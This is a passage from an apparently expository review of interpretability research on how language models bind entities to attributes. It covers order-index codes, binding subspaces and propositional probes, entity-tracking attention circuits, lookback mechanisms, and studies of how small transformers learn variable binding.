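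As in the examples, each object's average score over all the passages rose with the number of steps until the count matched its order index, and then fell. Dai and colleagues found the same pattern in five other sets of texts, in which people sold, moved, brought, pushed or applied things, and in Llama 3 8B, Qwen1.5 7B and Pythia 6.9B. They had to choose the step size for each model, for example 2.5 for Llama 2 and 0.65 for Llama 3.

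They also tried a steering vector made like the difference vectors of the 2023 mean intervention, keeping only the part in the plane of the two PCA directions. This worked about as well. Unlike in 2023, a single direction reaches all the other objects. The earlier method used a separate difference vector for each ID and did not require any particular arrangement of the IDs. Here the IDs seem to lie in order along a line.

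Dai and colleagues also tested FLoat-7B, a LLaMA model further trained on arithmetic, which does better on the box task. The edits changed its scores about twice as much as they changed Llama 2's, and the researchers suggest that the training made the order code more effective. But they set the edit strength α to 5.0 for FLoat and 3.0 for Llama 2, so the stronger edit could have produced the bigger effect without any difference in the code.

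### Token position and order index

These results seem to contradict the position independence that Feng and Steinhardt reported in 2023, because a box's place in the list controlled the answer.

Both can be true because "position" means two things. Token position counts tokens from the start of the text, while order index counts groups. Adding "As far as anyone in the village knows," to the start of the passage about Alice and Bob would increase the token position of every later word, but Alice would still come first and Bob second.

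The 2023 test changed token positions but not the vectors. Any code for "second group" in the vector at "Thailand" would have moved with that vector, so the test could not rule out an order code.

On its own, the steering experiment can't distinguish order from token position. In the box task, every clause has the same number of tokens, so the third box is always at the same token position, and a direction that increases with one also increases with the other. Dai and colleagues ran three controls to separate them:

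1. They put one fixed statement, such as "the PC is in Box Z", at the start of the passage, once or twice. The repeat adds tokens but no new box. This let them compare boxes with different order indices at the same token position. The line of increasing order was still there.
2. They put filler of various lengths at the start, from "OK" to "There is no particular reason". A vector's place along the direction correlated strongly with its order index and hardly at all with the length of the filler.
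3. They put a long string of "ah, ah" after the first pair and repeated the steering experiment. If a step moved the lookup to the token position where the second box used to be, it would now land on an "ah". The model still answered with the second object.

The filler test is probably the weakest of the three. All these models use rotary position embeddings, which don't add absolute positions to the residual stream, so one would expect little correlation with a shift that affects every token equally. The interjections are a better test because they change the distance between the first group and the others.

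The direction records the order in which things are mentioned, whether or not the text relates them. The researchers rewrote the passages so that nothing was in any box. In the new versions, someone sees an apple, there is a Box E somewhere else, and a bell and Box F lie scattered around. The order code of each object still correlated strongly with that of the box mentioned alongside it, only slightly less than before. A model can use this order as a binding ID when every box has one object and the two are mentioned together, because then objects and boxes with the same order index belong together.

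One number is not enough when a box has several objects. A shorter version of *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, from March 2025, analysed passages in which the first box held the first, third and sixth objects. Predicting the places of a box's objects well from its vector required more than 20 directions.

All the vectors in these experiments come from the final statement, not from the passage before it. The experiments therefore show that the model has the order index when it looks up the answer, but not how it counts the groups. Dai and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, and add that they don't identify which parts of the network create the code and which read it.

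### Finding the binding subspace

The 2023 experiments gave only the differences between ID vectors and did not reveal how the model recognises that a person's ID vector and a country's ID vector go together. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, proposed that a matrix H relates the two kinds of vector. The product

b_E(k)ᵀ H b_A(k′)

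should be large when k and k′ are the same and small when they differ. A product of this kind is bilinear, meaning that doubling either vector doubles the result.

One could estimate H by collecting many activations, labelling which ones belong together and fitting a matrix to them. But the matrix would then capture only the ID vectors in that collection. Feng and colleagues wanted to know how the model would respond to any vector, so they started from a passage with no binding information and measured which changes put it back:

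1. Take a passage about two people and two countries. Move the two people's ID vectors to the midpoint between them, by adding half of the difference vector to one and subtracting half from the other. Do the same for the countries. The model can no longer tell the pairs apart, so on average it gives the right country a probability of 0.5.
2. Add a small vector x to the first person and subtract it from the second. Add a small vector y to the first country and subtract it from the second.
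3. Ask where each person lives. The average probability of the right answer is the binding strength, F(x, y).

If only the people change, the model can tell them apart but has no way to link either one to a country, because the countries still look alike. F stays at 0.5, and it also stays there if only the countries change. It rises only when x and y match under H. So near zero,

F(x, y) ≈ 0.5 + xᵀHy

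up to a scaling factor. The entry of H in row i and column j is then the second derivative ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂yⱼ, which measures how much the effect of changing the i-th number of x depends on the j-th number of y. A table of second derivatives is called a Hessian. First derivatives would be useless here, because neither change does anything without the other.

Feng and colleagues used Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained further to follow instructions. The model's vectors have 5,120 numbers, so H has about 26 million entries. They computed H from 20 passages, which took about five hours, and split it into pairs of directions ranked by strength. The top 50 were enough to capture the binding information, and these directions define the binding subspace.

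To check this, they used passages about three people and swapped only the 50-dimensional part of two people's vectors. The model then answered as if the two had traded countries. The swap also worked with the third person, even though H came from passages about two people. Swapping random subspaces of any size did not switch the binding without also switching the names. A subspace trained by gradient descent to make swaps succeed worked between the first and second people but failed between the second and third.

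### From similarity to statements

To get a score for any two tokens s and t, Feng and colleagues take the vectors Z at those tokens in layer 15 of 40 and compute

d(s, t) = Z_sᵀ U S² Uᵀ Z_t

where U holds the 50 directions and S their strengths. In other words, they read off each vector's 50 coordinates in the subspace, multiply the coordinates in pairs, weight each product by the square of the direction's strength and add them up. This is the same kind of expression as the quadratic probes that Huang and colleagues used on a vision model, except that those multiply numbers within a single vector and this multiplies numbers from two tokens.

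The score shows which tokens belong together. To identify what those tokens are about, Feng and colleagues trained separate probes for names, countries, foods and occupations. Each probe has a direction for every word on its list, calculated as the average activation for that word minus the average over all the words. At each token, the probe picks the word whose direction fits best, or no word if none fits well enough. The program then attaches each country, food and occupation it has found to the name with the highest similarity score.

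Suppose the text is "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand." The name probe finds Alice and Bob, the country probe finds France and Thailand, and neither finds anything at "lives" or "in". Let the subspace have just two directions, with squared strengths of 4 and 1, and let the tokens have these made-up coordinates: Alice (1, 0), France (2, 1), Bob (−1, 1) and Thailand (−2, 0). The score for Alice and France is 4 × 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 × 1 = 8. The four scores are:

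| | Alice | Bob | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| **France** | 8 | −7 | Alice |
| **Thailand** | −8 | 8 | Bob |

The program returns lives(Alice, France) and lives(Bob, Thailand).

The "lives" part comes from the study's setup, not from the activations, because the setup allows only one relation between a person and each kind of attribute. A country always means "lives in", so a text in which Alice had fled France would presumably produce the same statement.

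Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple templates and tested them on three sets of texts, each describing the homes, jobs and favourite foods of two people. The first set used the templates. For the second, GPT-3.5-turbo rewrote the facts as short stories, and for the third it translated the stories into Spanish. Each text contains six statements, and an exact match means that the probes returned all six and no others. The overlap is the number of correct statements the probes returned, divided by the number of different statements in their list and the correct list combined. For comparison, the researchers also asked the model directly about each fact.

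| Texts | Probes: exact match | Probes: overlap | Asking the model: exact match | Asking the model: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Stories in Spanish | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |

Much of the drop comes from the word probes, not binding. On the Spanish stories, the food probe found exactly the right foods in only 58% of texts. If the four word probes made mistakes independently, all four would be right in about 35% of the Spanish texts, so even perfect binding could not have raised the 26% much.

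With a random 50-dimensional subspace in place of the real one, the probes never got all six statements right on the templates, and the overlap fell to 0.33. This overlap would be expected if the probes found every word but attached half of them to the wrong person, because the predicted and true sets would then share three of nine distinct statements.

When texts began with an instruction to always answer the opposite, the model's own answers fully matched the text on only 7% of the templates, compared with 98% for the probes. The probes also stayed closer to the text when fine-tuning or gender stereotypes pushed the model towards wrong answers.

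The philosopher David Chalmers points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that someone has to choose the probes' concepts in advance, so the probes can't reveal a proposition that nobody expected. They also cover only what the model represents as true, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend them to goals or probabilities.

The texts also describe situations that do not change. When the contents of boxes change during a passage, even a much larger model may not keep a complete record in one place. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) probed Llama-3.1-70B and did not find a consistent record of the overall state in the vector at the final token. This does not conflict with the results of Feng and colleagues, whose probes read each fact from its own tokens.

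### The attention heads that track entities

Neither group looked for the attention heads that produce and compare these codes. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) searched for them in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, using the original LLaMA-7B and the box task with seven boxes. The object comes before the box in the passage but after it in the final statement, so the model can't answer by finding an earlier copy of the statement and continuing it.

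They searched backwards from the answer with a method called path patching. Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output for every later part of the network. Path patching replaces only what one component passes to one other component, in this case with activations from a passage with random boxes and objects. The researchers first found the heads that most directly affected the answer, then the heads that fed those heads, and so on back to the passage. After they removed heads that contributed less than 1%, 72 were left, in four groups:

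| Group | Heads | Token where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure Reader | 5 | The box letter in the passage | Collect information from the letter's own clause |
| Position Detector | 20 | The box letter in the final statement | Find the place of the box's object |
| Position Transmitter | 7 | The last token | Copy that place to the last token |
| Value Fetcher | 40 | The last token | Attend to the object at that place and copy it |

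The 72 entries come from 67 different heads because heads that act at more than one token are counted once per token. A set of components like this, with the connections between them, is called a circuit.

Suppose the second clause is "the lamp is in Box T" and the passage ends with "Box T contains the". Structure Reader heads at the first T gather information about its clause. Position Detector heads at the second T copy this information from the first T and use it to determine that the object is the second one. Position Transmitter heads copy this position to the final "the", where it becomes part of the Value Fetcher heads' queries. These heads therefore attend to "lamp" and copy it directly into the answer, without the word passing through either T.

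Of the 20 Position Detector heads, 17 are in layers 7 to 13. In the closely related Llama 2 7B, Dai and colleagues found that editing the order code had the most effect in layers 7 to 15, at the same token. The heads seem to carry out the same step that Dai and colleagues found by studying the vector the heads write to.

The evidence that the middle groups carry a position, and not an object or a box letter, comes from a method that *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (Davies, Nadeau and colleagues, 2023) used in an earlier form. The paper studied LLaMA-13B on arithmetic problems that give x and y two-digit values and ask for their sum or difference. To find the parts of the model that fetch the value of x, Davies and colleagues specified how those parts should behave under patching. Patching in activations from a problem with a different x should change the answer to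 match the new x, while activations from a problem that differs only in the operation should leave the answer the same.

An optimisation procedure then searched 1,640 components for a small set with both properties. It found nine attention heads and one MLP, a layer that processes each token separately. On new problems, patching them moved the answer to the new x 84% of the time and left the answer unchanged 82% of the time when the operation changed. For multiplication, which the search had not included, the figures were 84% and 91%. When the researchers required only the first property, the procedure chose a cluster of late MLPs, which probably write the finished answer. Davies and colleagues used 90 training examples and presented the work as a proof of concept.

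Prakash and colleagues applied the same approach to the box task. In one example, the original passage has a document, a pot and a cross in Boxes X, Y and Z, and the question is about Box X. A second passage has a book, a cup and a computer in Boxes A, B and C, and the question is about Box C. If heads carry the object itself, patching them from the second passage into the first should produce "computer". If they carry the object's position, it should produce "cross", which comes third in the original passage. All 40 Value Fetcher heads carried the object. Most of the Position Detector heads (14 of 20) and Position Transmitter heads (5 of 7) carried the position. The Structure Reader heads did not respond clearly to any of the tests, and the researchers named them after what they attend to.

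"Place" here could mean token position or order index, because all the clauses have the same length. Prakash and colleagues mention early evidence that the place is relative to the passage, not the whole text. Dai and colleagues' controls on the same kind of task point to the order index.

### How much the circuit explains

To measure how much of the model's ability the circuit accounts for, Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output and left all the MLPs in place. Faithfulness is the accuracy of this reduced model divided by that of the full model. Guessing among the seven objects would give 14% accuracy. Prakash and colleagues then tested the same set of heads in three fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B.

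| Model | Further training | Full model | Circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with a method that adds a small set of weights | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, with changes to all the weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored about zero. But a faithful circuit can still leave out heads that matter. With all the Value Fetcher heads removed, the circuit scored 0% and the full model 19%. With the Position Transmitter heads removed, the circuit scored 2% and the full model 23%. So the full model can partly compensate for the missing heads, and Prakash and colleagues suggest that backup heads account for some of this.

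Training on arithmetic raised accuracy on the box task from 66% to 82%. The original circuit still accounted for most, but not all, of the arithmetic models' performance on the task. The researchers repeated the search in Goat-7B and found a circuit of 175 heads, including 54 of the original 72, in the same four groups with the same functions. They concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened the existing mechanism rather than replacing it.

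When the researchers kept only the 175 heads of this larger circuit active in the original model, LLaMA-7B, its accuracy rose from 66% to 77%. The base model evidently had a better way of doing the task than it usually used, but some of its other heads interfered.

To find out which step had improved, they patched activations between models, running the same text through Goat-7B and LLaMA-7B and copying the outputs of one group of heads at a time from Goat-7B into LLaMA-7B. Copying the Value Fetcher outputs gave LLaMA-7B the full accuracy of the fine-tuned model, and copying the Position Transmitter outputs also helped considerably. The Value Fetcher result is less informative, because the output of those heads already contains the answer, including any improvement from earlier steps. The Position Transmitter result suggests that a better code for position accounts for part of the gain. The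 copying could only work if the two models still represent this information in much the same way.

The circuit may not carry over to unrelated models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tests three models with about a billion parameters each on the simplest version of the task, with two people and two cities. Pythia 1B chose the right city only 49% of the time. The five highest-ranking heads in a search for its binding heads attended nearly as much to the wrong city as to the right one, and mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, which often receives attention that serves no other purpose. OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B did much better, at 79% and 91%, but the heads that mattered most in them were a different kind that mainly attends to the previous token. Such a search always returns a list of top heads, whether or not the model has a binding circuit.

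### Retrieval by order at the end of 2024

By the end of 2024, the prevailing account was that a model finds a bound item mainly by its place in the list. Prakash and colleagues concluded that LLaMA-7B tracks entities primarily through positional information, and Dai and colleagues concluded that the order code is the prototype for the binding ID. On this view, the model identifies Box T as the second box and then retrieves the second object.

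In nearly all the experiments behind this account, the boxes and the objects came in the same order, so a model that relied on order alone would always have been right. Feng and colleagues tested one case where it would be wrong. In "Alice and Bob are friends. The latter lives in Thailand, the former in France", the countries come in the reverse order of the names. The probes would get every such text wrong if the binding subspace contained only order, and 25% right if they assigned each country to a name at random. They got 44% right. In 78% of the failures they had assigned both countries to the same person, and accuracy rose to 76% when the researchers required one country for each person.

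So the subspace partly encodes the real pairing and partly the order, and the two can interfere. The model itself had trouble with unusual orders. Given sentences of the form "Alice, unlike Bob who lives in Thailand, lives in France", it tended to name Alice twice when asked for the two people.

The steering experiments don't show how much order contributes either. A strong enough push along the order direction redirects the answer, but it could also override other information that the model normally uses, such as the name of the box. Every push started from the first box in the list.

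The evidence is also weaker for longer lists. Feng and Steinhardt used two or three pairs, and Feng and colleagues mostly used two people. When they added a third, their similarity score no longer clearly separated the second person from the third. Dai and colleagues and Prakash and colleagues both used seven boxes, and with that many, LLaMA-7B gave the wrong object a third of the time. None of these experiments went beyond seven groups, and the account of retrieval by order changed when researchers tested longer lists in 2025.

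## 2025: pointers and addresses, and how models learn to bind

Prakash and colleagues' 2024 study of the box task followed the order code from the question to the answer, but it did not show what a model writes onto the tokens of the passage so that it can find the right object later. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked this out for short stories about what characters believe, and they call the process a lookback. Other studies from 2025 and 2026 trained models from scratch to see how binding arises.

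### How a lookback works

A model reads the passage before it sees the question. It can't prepare an answer to everything someone might ask, but it can label information so that it is easy to find later. According to Prakash and colleagues, it does this in four steps:

1. An early token holds a reference, such as the code for "first character" at the token "Bob".
2. Attention copies the reference to a later token that holds something worth retrieving. This copy is the address, and the information beside it is the payload.
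3. Attention also copies the reference to a still later token, where the model needs the payload. This copy is the pointer.
4. At that token, an attention head turns the pointer into a query. The key made from the address matches this query better than the other keys do, so the head attends to the token with the address and copies the payload.

The terms come from programming, where a pointer is a value that gives the location of another value. In a language model, the pointer and the address need not be identical vectors, as long as the query made from the pointer matches the key made from the address. The same is true of the two halves of a binding ID.

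### One story from beginning to end

The stories come from CausalToM, a dataset the researchers wrote for this purpose. In one, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Under the instructions, characters have beliefs only about what they did or saw, and the answer is otherwise "unknown". So Bob believes the bottle contains beer, but the right answer for what he believes the cup contains is "unknown".

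The model has to bind triples here: Bob, bottle and beer, and Carla, cup and coffee. The main experiments used Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers and answers 95% of these questions correctly. When the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains, the account runs as follows:

| Layers | Token | What its vector carries |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | "Bob" and "bottle" in the story | Order codes: first character, first object |
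| 33–38 | "beer" | Copies of both codes (the address) and the code for "first state" (the payload) |
| By 34 | The last token of the prompt | Copies of the codes for the character and object in the question (the pointer) |
| 34–52 | The last token | "First state" |
| From 56 | The last token | The word "beer" |

This sequence has two lookbacks. In the binding lookback, the model uses the character and the object to find the place of the drink. In the answer lookback, it uses that place to find the drink itself, so "first state" is the payload of the binding lookback and the pointer of the answer lookback.

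A toy version shows why the address needs codes for both the character and the object. Let (1, 0) stand for "first" and (0, 1) for "second", and write the character's code followed by the object's. The address at "beer" is then (1, 0, 1, 0) and the address at "coffee" is (0, 1, 0, 1). The scores are dot products:

| Question | Pointer | Score at "beer" | Score at "coffee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, bottle | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
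| Carla, cup | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| Bob, cup | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Bob and the cup together match only half of each address, so the correct answer is "unknown". If the model had used a code for the character alone, it would have retrieved "beer".

### Testing each step by patching

Prakash and colleagues wrote the account as an algorithm and tested each step on 80 pairs of stories. They replaced a vector in the model, made the matching replacement in the algorithm, and checked whether the two gave the same answer. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the answers match.

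For the answer lookback, suppose the question about the original story is what Carla believes the cup contains, so the answer is "coffee". In the source story Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob then fills the bottle with something else. The researchers copied the vector at the last token from the source run into the original run. The answer should depend on what that vector carries:

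| If the vector carries | The answer should be |
|---|---|
| The drink itself | tea |
| The place of the drink (first) | beer |
| Only the names "Carla" and "cup" | coffee |

When they patched any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. When they patched layers after 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 cases. So the last token carries the answer's location in the middle layers and the word itself in the late ones. For the earlier steps, the researchers plot accuracy by layer, and the first table gives the ranges where it is high.

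To test the address and its payload, researchers used a source story with the same two sentences in the opposite order. They replaced each drink's vector in the original story with the same drink's vector from the source, where that drink came in the other position. The words stayed the same, but the model's answer switched to the other drink when they patched layers 33 to 38.

To test the original order codes, the researchers swapped the vectors at the characters and objects in layers 20 to 34 and froze the vectors at the drinks, so the pointer changed but the address did not. The answer switched to the other drink. Without the freeze, the swap changed the pointer and the address together, so they still matched and the answer mostly stayed the same. The 2023 mean interventions produced the same pattern.

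The pointer should also appear in queries, but in Llama models Oh and Demberg found binding information mainly in keys. This doesn't contradict the lookback account, which relies on patches to the residual stream, but it suggests that queries and keys may represent binding differently across model families.

### Beliefs about what others do, and other stories

Some CausalToM stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions, and then the right answer about Bob and the cup is "coffee". Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback for this, with a code for the sentence about who can see whom. They patched in activations from a story where the character could see the other one:

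- Patching only the tokens of that sentence changed the answer in layers 10 to 23.
- Patching only the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31.
- Patching both changed it from layer 10 onwards.

Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch was enough alone. Each one changes only the address or only the pointer, so the two no longer match. The researchers think this lookback retrieves the order code of the character whose actions the other can see, but a story with two characters isn't enough to confirm this.

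The same patches gave similar results in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Of the 15 models tested, only these two and the first model scored above 80% both with and without the sentences about visibility, so the results describe models that are good at the task. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 72% without those sentences and 31% with them. With three characters, all three models could still do the version without visibility, and the researchers confirmed the mechanism there in Qwen, but none reliably solved the version with visibility.

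They also ran some of the tests on BigToM, an existing set of more natural stories, and call the results preliminary. They found order codes and lookbacks in similar layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but the codes lay in different subspaces from those for CausalToM. This fits poorly with Feng and Steinhardt's suggestion that a model may reserve one subspace for all binding, and it suggests that a model can repeat the same procedure with different codes.

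In CausalToM, as in most of the 2024 experiments, order always predicts the pairing, because the first character handles the first object and fills it with the first drink. The experiments therefore can't show what the model would do if order didn't match the pairing.

### Working out which item to look up

In the restaurant story, the question names the character and the object, so the model can copy the pointer from them. In other tasks, the model has to work out what to look up. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studies one such task. Each prompt contains triples of random word pieces, such as "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", and ends with an unfinished triple, such as "ks ixe". All the triples in a prompt follow the same rule, either ABA or ABB. Here the rule is ABA, so the missing piece is "ks".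 Llama-3.1 70B got 95% of such problems right after two examples.

A and B are variables in this task, and the pieces are their values. Yang and colleagues found three kinds of attention heads:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, turn words into variables. At the second "iac", such a head compares words and attends to the first "iac". It copies that token's place in the triple, not the word, so the vector at the second "iac" now says "same as the first item", which is what A means.
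2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, predict the next variable. At the end of the prompt, they attend to the last items of the finished triples and find A there, which makes A the prediction for the unfinished one.
3. **Retrieval heads**, in late layers, turn the variable back into a word. They use A as the query, attend to "ks" and copy it.

The retrieval step resembles the answer lookback, since the model uses a code for a place to find the word there. Unlike in the answer lookback, the symbolic induction heads compute this code from the pattern in the examples.

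To find the heads, Yang and colleagues patched between prompts in which the same word stands for different variables. For example, "iac ilege iac" and "ilege iac iac" both end with "iac", but it stands for A in the first and B in the second. Patching a head that carries only the word changes nothing, while patching one that carries the variable should make the model complete the unfinished triple by the other rule. They measured how far each patch moved the scores of the two possible answers. The effect appeared in early layers at the last item of each example, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. Patches between prompts with the same rule but different words in the last triple had their effect in late layers.

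The outputs of the abstraction and induction heads also contained some information about the particular words, so they aren't pure variables. But a decoder trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of words was still over 98% accurate on completely different words. When the researchers removed the heads of any one type, starting with the most important, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Removing the least important heads from the same layers had the same effect only when almost all the heads were gone.

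They tested 13 models, and all except the GPT-2 models performed nearly perfectly and had all three kinds of heads. The GPT-2 models performed poorly, and the evidence for the heads in them was weak. The three stages also appeared in analogies between letter strings and between words. Wessel found in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* that the circuit is already present and working when a prompt has too few examples for the model to do well. The causal effect of each head increased up to eightfold between one example and ten.

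These results do not show how the model binds "ks" to A. Yang and colleagues assume this step, and suggest that the model adds a vector for the variable to the vector for the word, as in the 2023 account. They also connect the results to the dispute that Fodor and Pylyshyn began. Some critics had argued that networks need built-in machinery for symbols. Evidently they don't, but they may need to learn something similar, which the critics could fairly count in their favour.

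### Learning to follow assignments

A trained model shows what it ended up with, not how it got there. For their study of training, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, built a transformer of 37.8 million parameters that saw nothing but short programs. Each program has 16 lines that assign a digit or another variable to a variable, and a last line that asks for the value of one of them. A shorter example is:

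```
a = 1
b = a
d = 2
e = d
c = b
f = e
#c:
```

The answer is 1, because c leads to b, b to a, and a to 1. The other three lines are distractors. The programs in the dataset require between one and four such steps, or hops. After training on 450,000 programs, the model got more than 99.9% of new ones right. The improvement came in jumps:

| Training steps | Accuracy | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0–800 | About 12% | Gives a digit, more or less at random |
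| 1,200–14,000 | 56% | Often gives the digit on line 1 or line 2 |
| 34,000–105,400 | 99%, later above 99.9% | Follows the chain of assignments |

Five further runs from different random starting points went through the same three phases.

In the middle phase, the model relies on a shortcut. Wu and colleagues generated programs in a way that favours long chains, which tend to start near the top, so the digit on line 1 is often the answer. In this phase the model got over 90% of programs right when the answer was on line 1, and about 65% when it was on line 2. The researchers had already tried to remove shortcuts by putting several long chains in each program, because with simpler programs models could do well by picking the value at the end of the longest chain.

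To see how the fully trained model works, they changed the digit at the start of the chain and patched activations from the altered run into the original. When the answer was not on line 1, the digit moved down the chain one hop at a time, through the tokens on the right-hand side of each assignment. Two heads in layers 6 and 7 were mainly responsible for the first hop, and three in layers 7 to 9 for the next two. One head in layer 8 contributed to both of those later hops, so the model doesn't use an entirely separate mechanism for each hop.

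When the answer was on line 1, the first layer usually moved the digit straight to the last token, as it had in the middle phase. Patching that route worked more than 80% of the time throughout training. The line-1 shortcut therefore survived in the final model, where the general mechanism overrides it if the shortcut would give the wrong answer. The line-2 shortcut mattered only early in training.

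The shortcut affects accuracy only on programs unlike those in training. Wu and colleagues tested programs of 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high at all lengths when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when it was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. Similarly, the model could follow chains of up to 13 hops, far beyond the four in training, as long as the answer was not on the first two lines. Testing only familiar lengths would have shown near-perfect binding and missed that the model was partly guessing based on where answers usually are.

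The model stores bindings much as a lookback requires. In the vector at the right-hand side of an assignment, Wu and colleagues found one set of 10 directions for the digit and another of 26 for the variable's name. Swapping only the digit part gave the expected new answer 92% of the time, and swapping only the name part gave it 87% of the time. In effect, the name is an address and the digit is a payload. Here the address identifies the variable, whereas in the restaurant story it records a position in a list. A name is more useful than a position when variables are assigned in random order and any of them can be queried.

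They also looked for a complete table of variables and values by training probes on the vectors at the end of each line. The best probe got 31% of the assigned values right and the whole table right only 9% of the time. The model seems to keep each binding where it appears in the program and to fetch it only if the question requires it.

### Why binding comes late

A long plateau before binding appears is common in this research. Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, attribute it to competition within attention. Frequent tokens such as "=" and ";" are easy to predict from their neighbours, so a model learns to attend to them first. The strength of the training signal for the score of any other token is proportional to the attention it already receives. If one punctuation token has a score of s₁ and the token with the needed value has a score of s₂, then

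weight on the needed token ≈ e^−(s₁ − s₂)

When the scores differ by 5, the weight is about 0.007, so the model would already need to attend to the right token to learn to attend to it.

The theory predicts that models learn to bind faster when the signal from syntax is weaker. Zhao and Du tested this on a small transformer trained on artificial code. The model learned faster when they either removed the training signal from syntax tokens or left those tokens out of the data. It learned more slowly when they added noise to the training signal for variables. They report the same speed-up when they removed common function words from sentences that link entities.

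The evidence from real language models is more indirect. In Pythia-160M, Zhao and Du measured how closely the training updates aligned with the direction that would link a variable to its source. This alignment was near zero at first, jumped briefly at around step 5,000 and rose steadily from step 20,000. It describes the training signal, not whether the model binds correctly. Another possible explanation for the plateau in Wu and colleagues' model is that a shortcut that was right 56% of the time left less to gain from a better method.

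### What kind of data favours abstract codes

Li and Webb varied the data to see when a model learns a code that doesn't depend on particular words. Their main measure is the flip rate. On the binding task, with its two pairs and a query (e₁ a₁ e₂ a₂ e), Li and Webb obtain it like this:

1. Run the trained model on many sequences that ask about the first entity, and average the residual stream vectors at the query token. Do the same for sequences that ask about the second entity. These two averages serve as the ID vectors.
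2. Take new sequences, with entities that played no part in the averages. If the query is about the first entity, subtract the first ID vector at the query token and add the second. If it is about the second entity, do the reverse.
3. Count a flip when the model now gives the attribute of the other entity. The flip rate is the share of sequences that flip.

A model that had only memorised which words go together would have no general vector for "first pair", so swapping the averages should not reliably make it output the other attribute.

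This rate fell from 100% to 44% when every token kept a single role, and to 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens. It was at or near 100% with all the larger vocabularies. Five tokens allow fewer than a thousand different sequences, so models could plausibly have memorized them instead.

The transformer seems to answer in two stages. Patches between sequences that differed in the position of the queried pair took effect in the first layer, mainly through two heads. Patches that exchanged the attributes had a more spread-out effect, strongest in the fourth to sixth layers. Llama-3-70B follows the same order, finding the position first and then the word.

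Li and Webb ran more variations on a version of the ABA and ABB task. There the edit exchanges the average vectors for the two rules, and a flip means that the model follows the opposite rule:

| What varied | Least varied data | Flip rate | More varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens or more | Near 100% |
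| Rules (100 tokens) | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Tokens that always fill one role | All | Near 0% | None | 98% |

The low flip rates don't all have the same cause. With 200 examples, the model failed on new sequences. When each token kept a single role, the model did nearly perfectly on new sequences of the familiar kind, but it failed when the researchers gave the tokens the opposite roles, unless the vocabulary was large.

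A low flip rate can also be temporary. With 50 tokens, the flip rate was 0% when the model first reached 95% accuracy and rose much later in training. A transformer with half a million parameters instead of 86 million already had a flip rate of 96% at that accuracy. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller model lacked the capacity for the statistical solution that the larger model learned first.

These results support the claim that varied data favours abstract codes. They also count against the view that attention is necessary, since the network without attention reached 100% on both the rule task and binding. The evidence from that network is somewhat less precise because the network has no separate vector for each token, so the researchers had to add the ID vectors to its whole internal state.

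Large language models may acquire binding for a different reason. The models here are small, and their five-token sequences contain only two pairs, so a code with two values is enough, and "first" and "second" would work as well as a more abstract label. Even on the rule task, these models learned only part of the mechanism that Yang and colleagues found in pretrained models. They had symbol abstraction heads, but they applied the rule by rotating the vector at the last token, without symbolic induction or retrieval heads.

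Varying the words is also not enough to stop a model from relying on order. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, trained a 12-layer transformer on texts that list coloured shapes, pair each shape with an item, and end with a question about which item goes with a given colour. The texts drew on 216 colours and 216 shapes, but none had more than eight objects. The model scored 100% on texts of that size and 37.2% on longer ones. Patching showed that it linked colours to shapes almost entirely by their place in the list.

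They then trained the same model with pictures in place of the list of shapes, and finally on a mixture of pictures and text, still with at most eight objects. Its accuracy on long texts rose to 69.5%, and it switched from matching by position to matching by content. They suggest this is because an object can appear anywhere in a picture, so its position among the tokens is a poor guide.

Pictures also take up many more tokens than words, which alone might have helped. To check this, the researchers padded the texts with meaningless tokens. This raised the text-only model to 57.5%, so the extra tokens explain only part of the gain. Padding and pictures together gave 83.6%.

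The strategy varied with the image encoder and the random starting point. But the same shift appeared in pretrained models, where versions that also handle images relied less on order than the text models they came from. On a text-only retrieval test, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0%, compared with 62.6% for Qwen3-8B.

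## Late 2025: positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval

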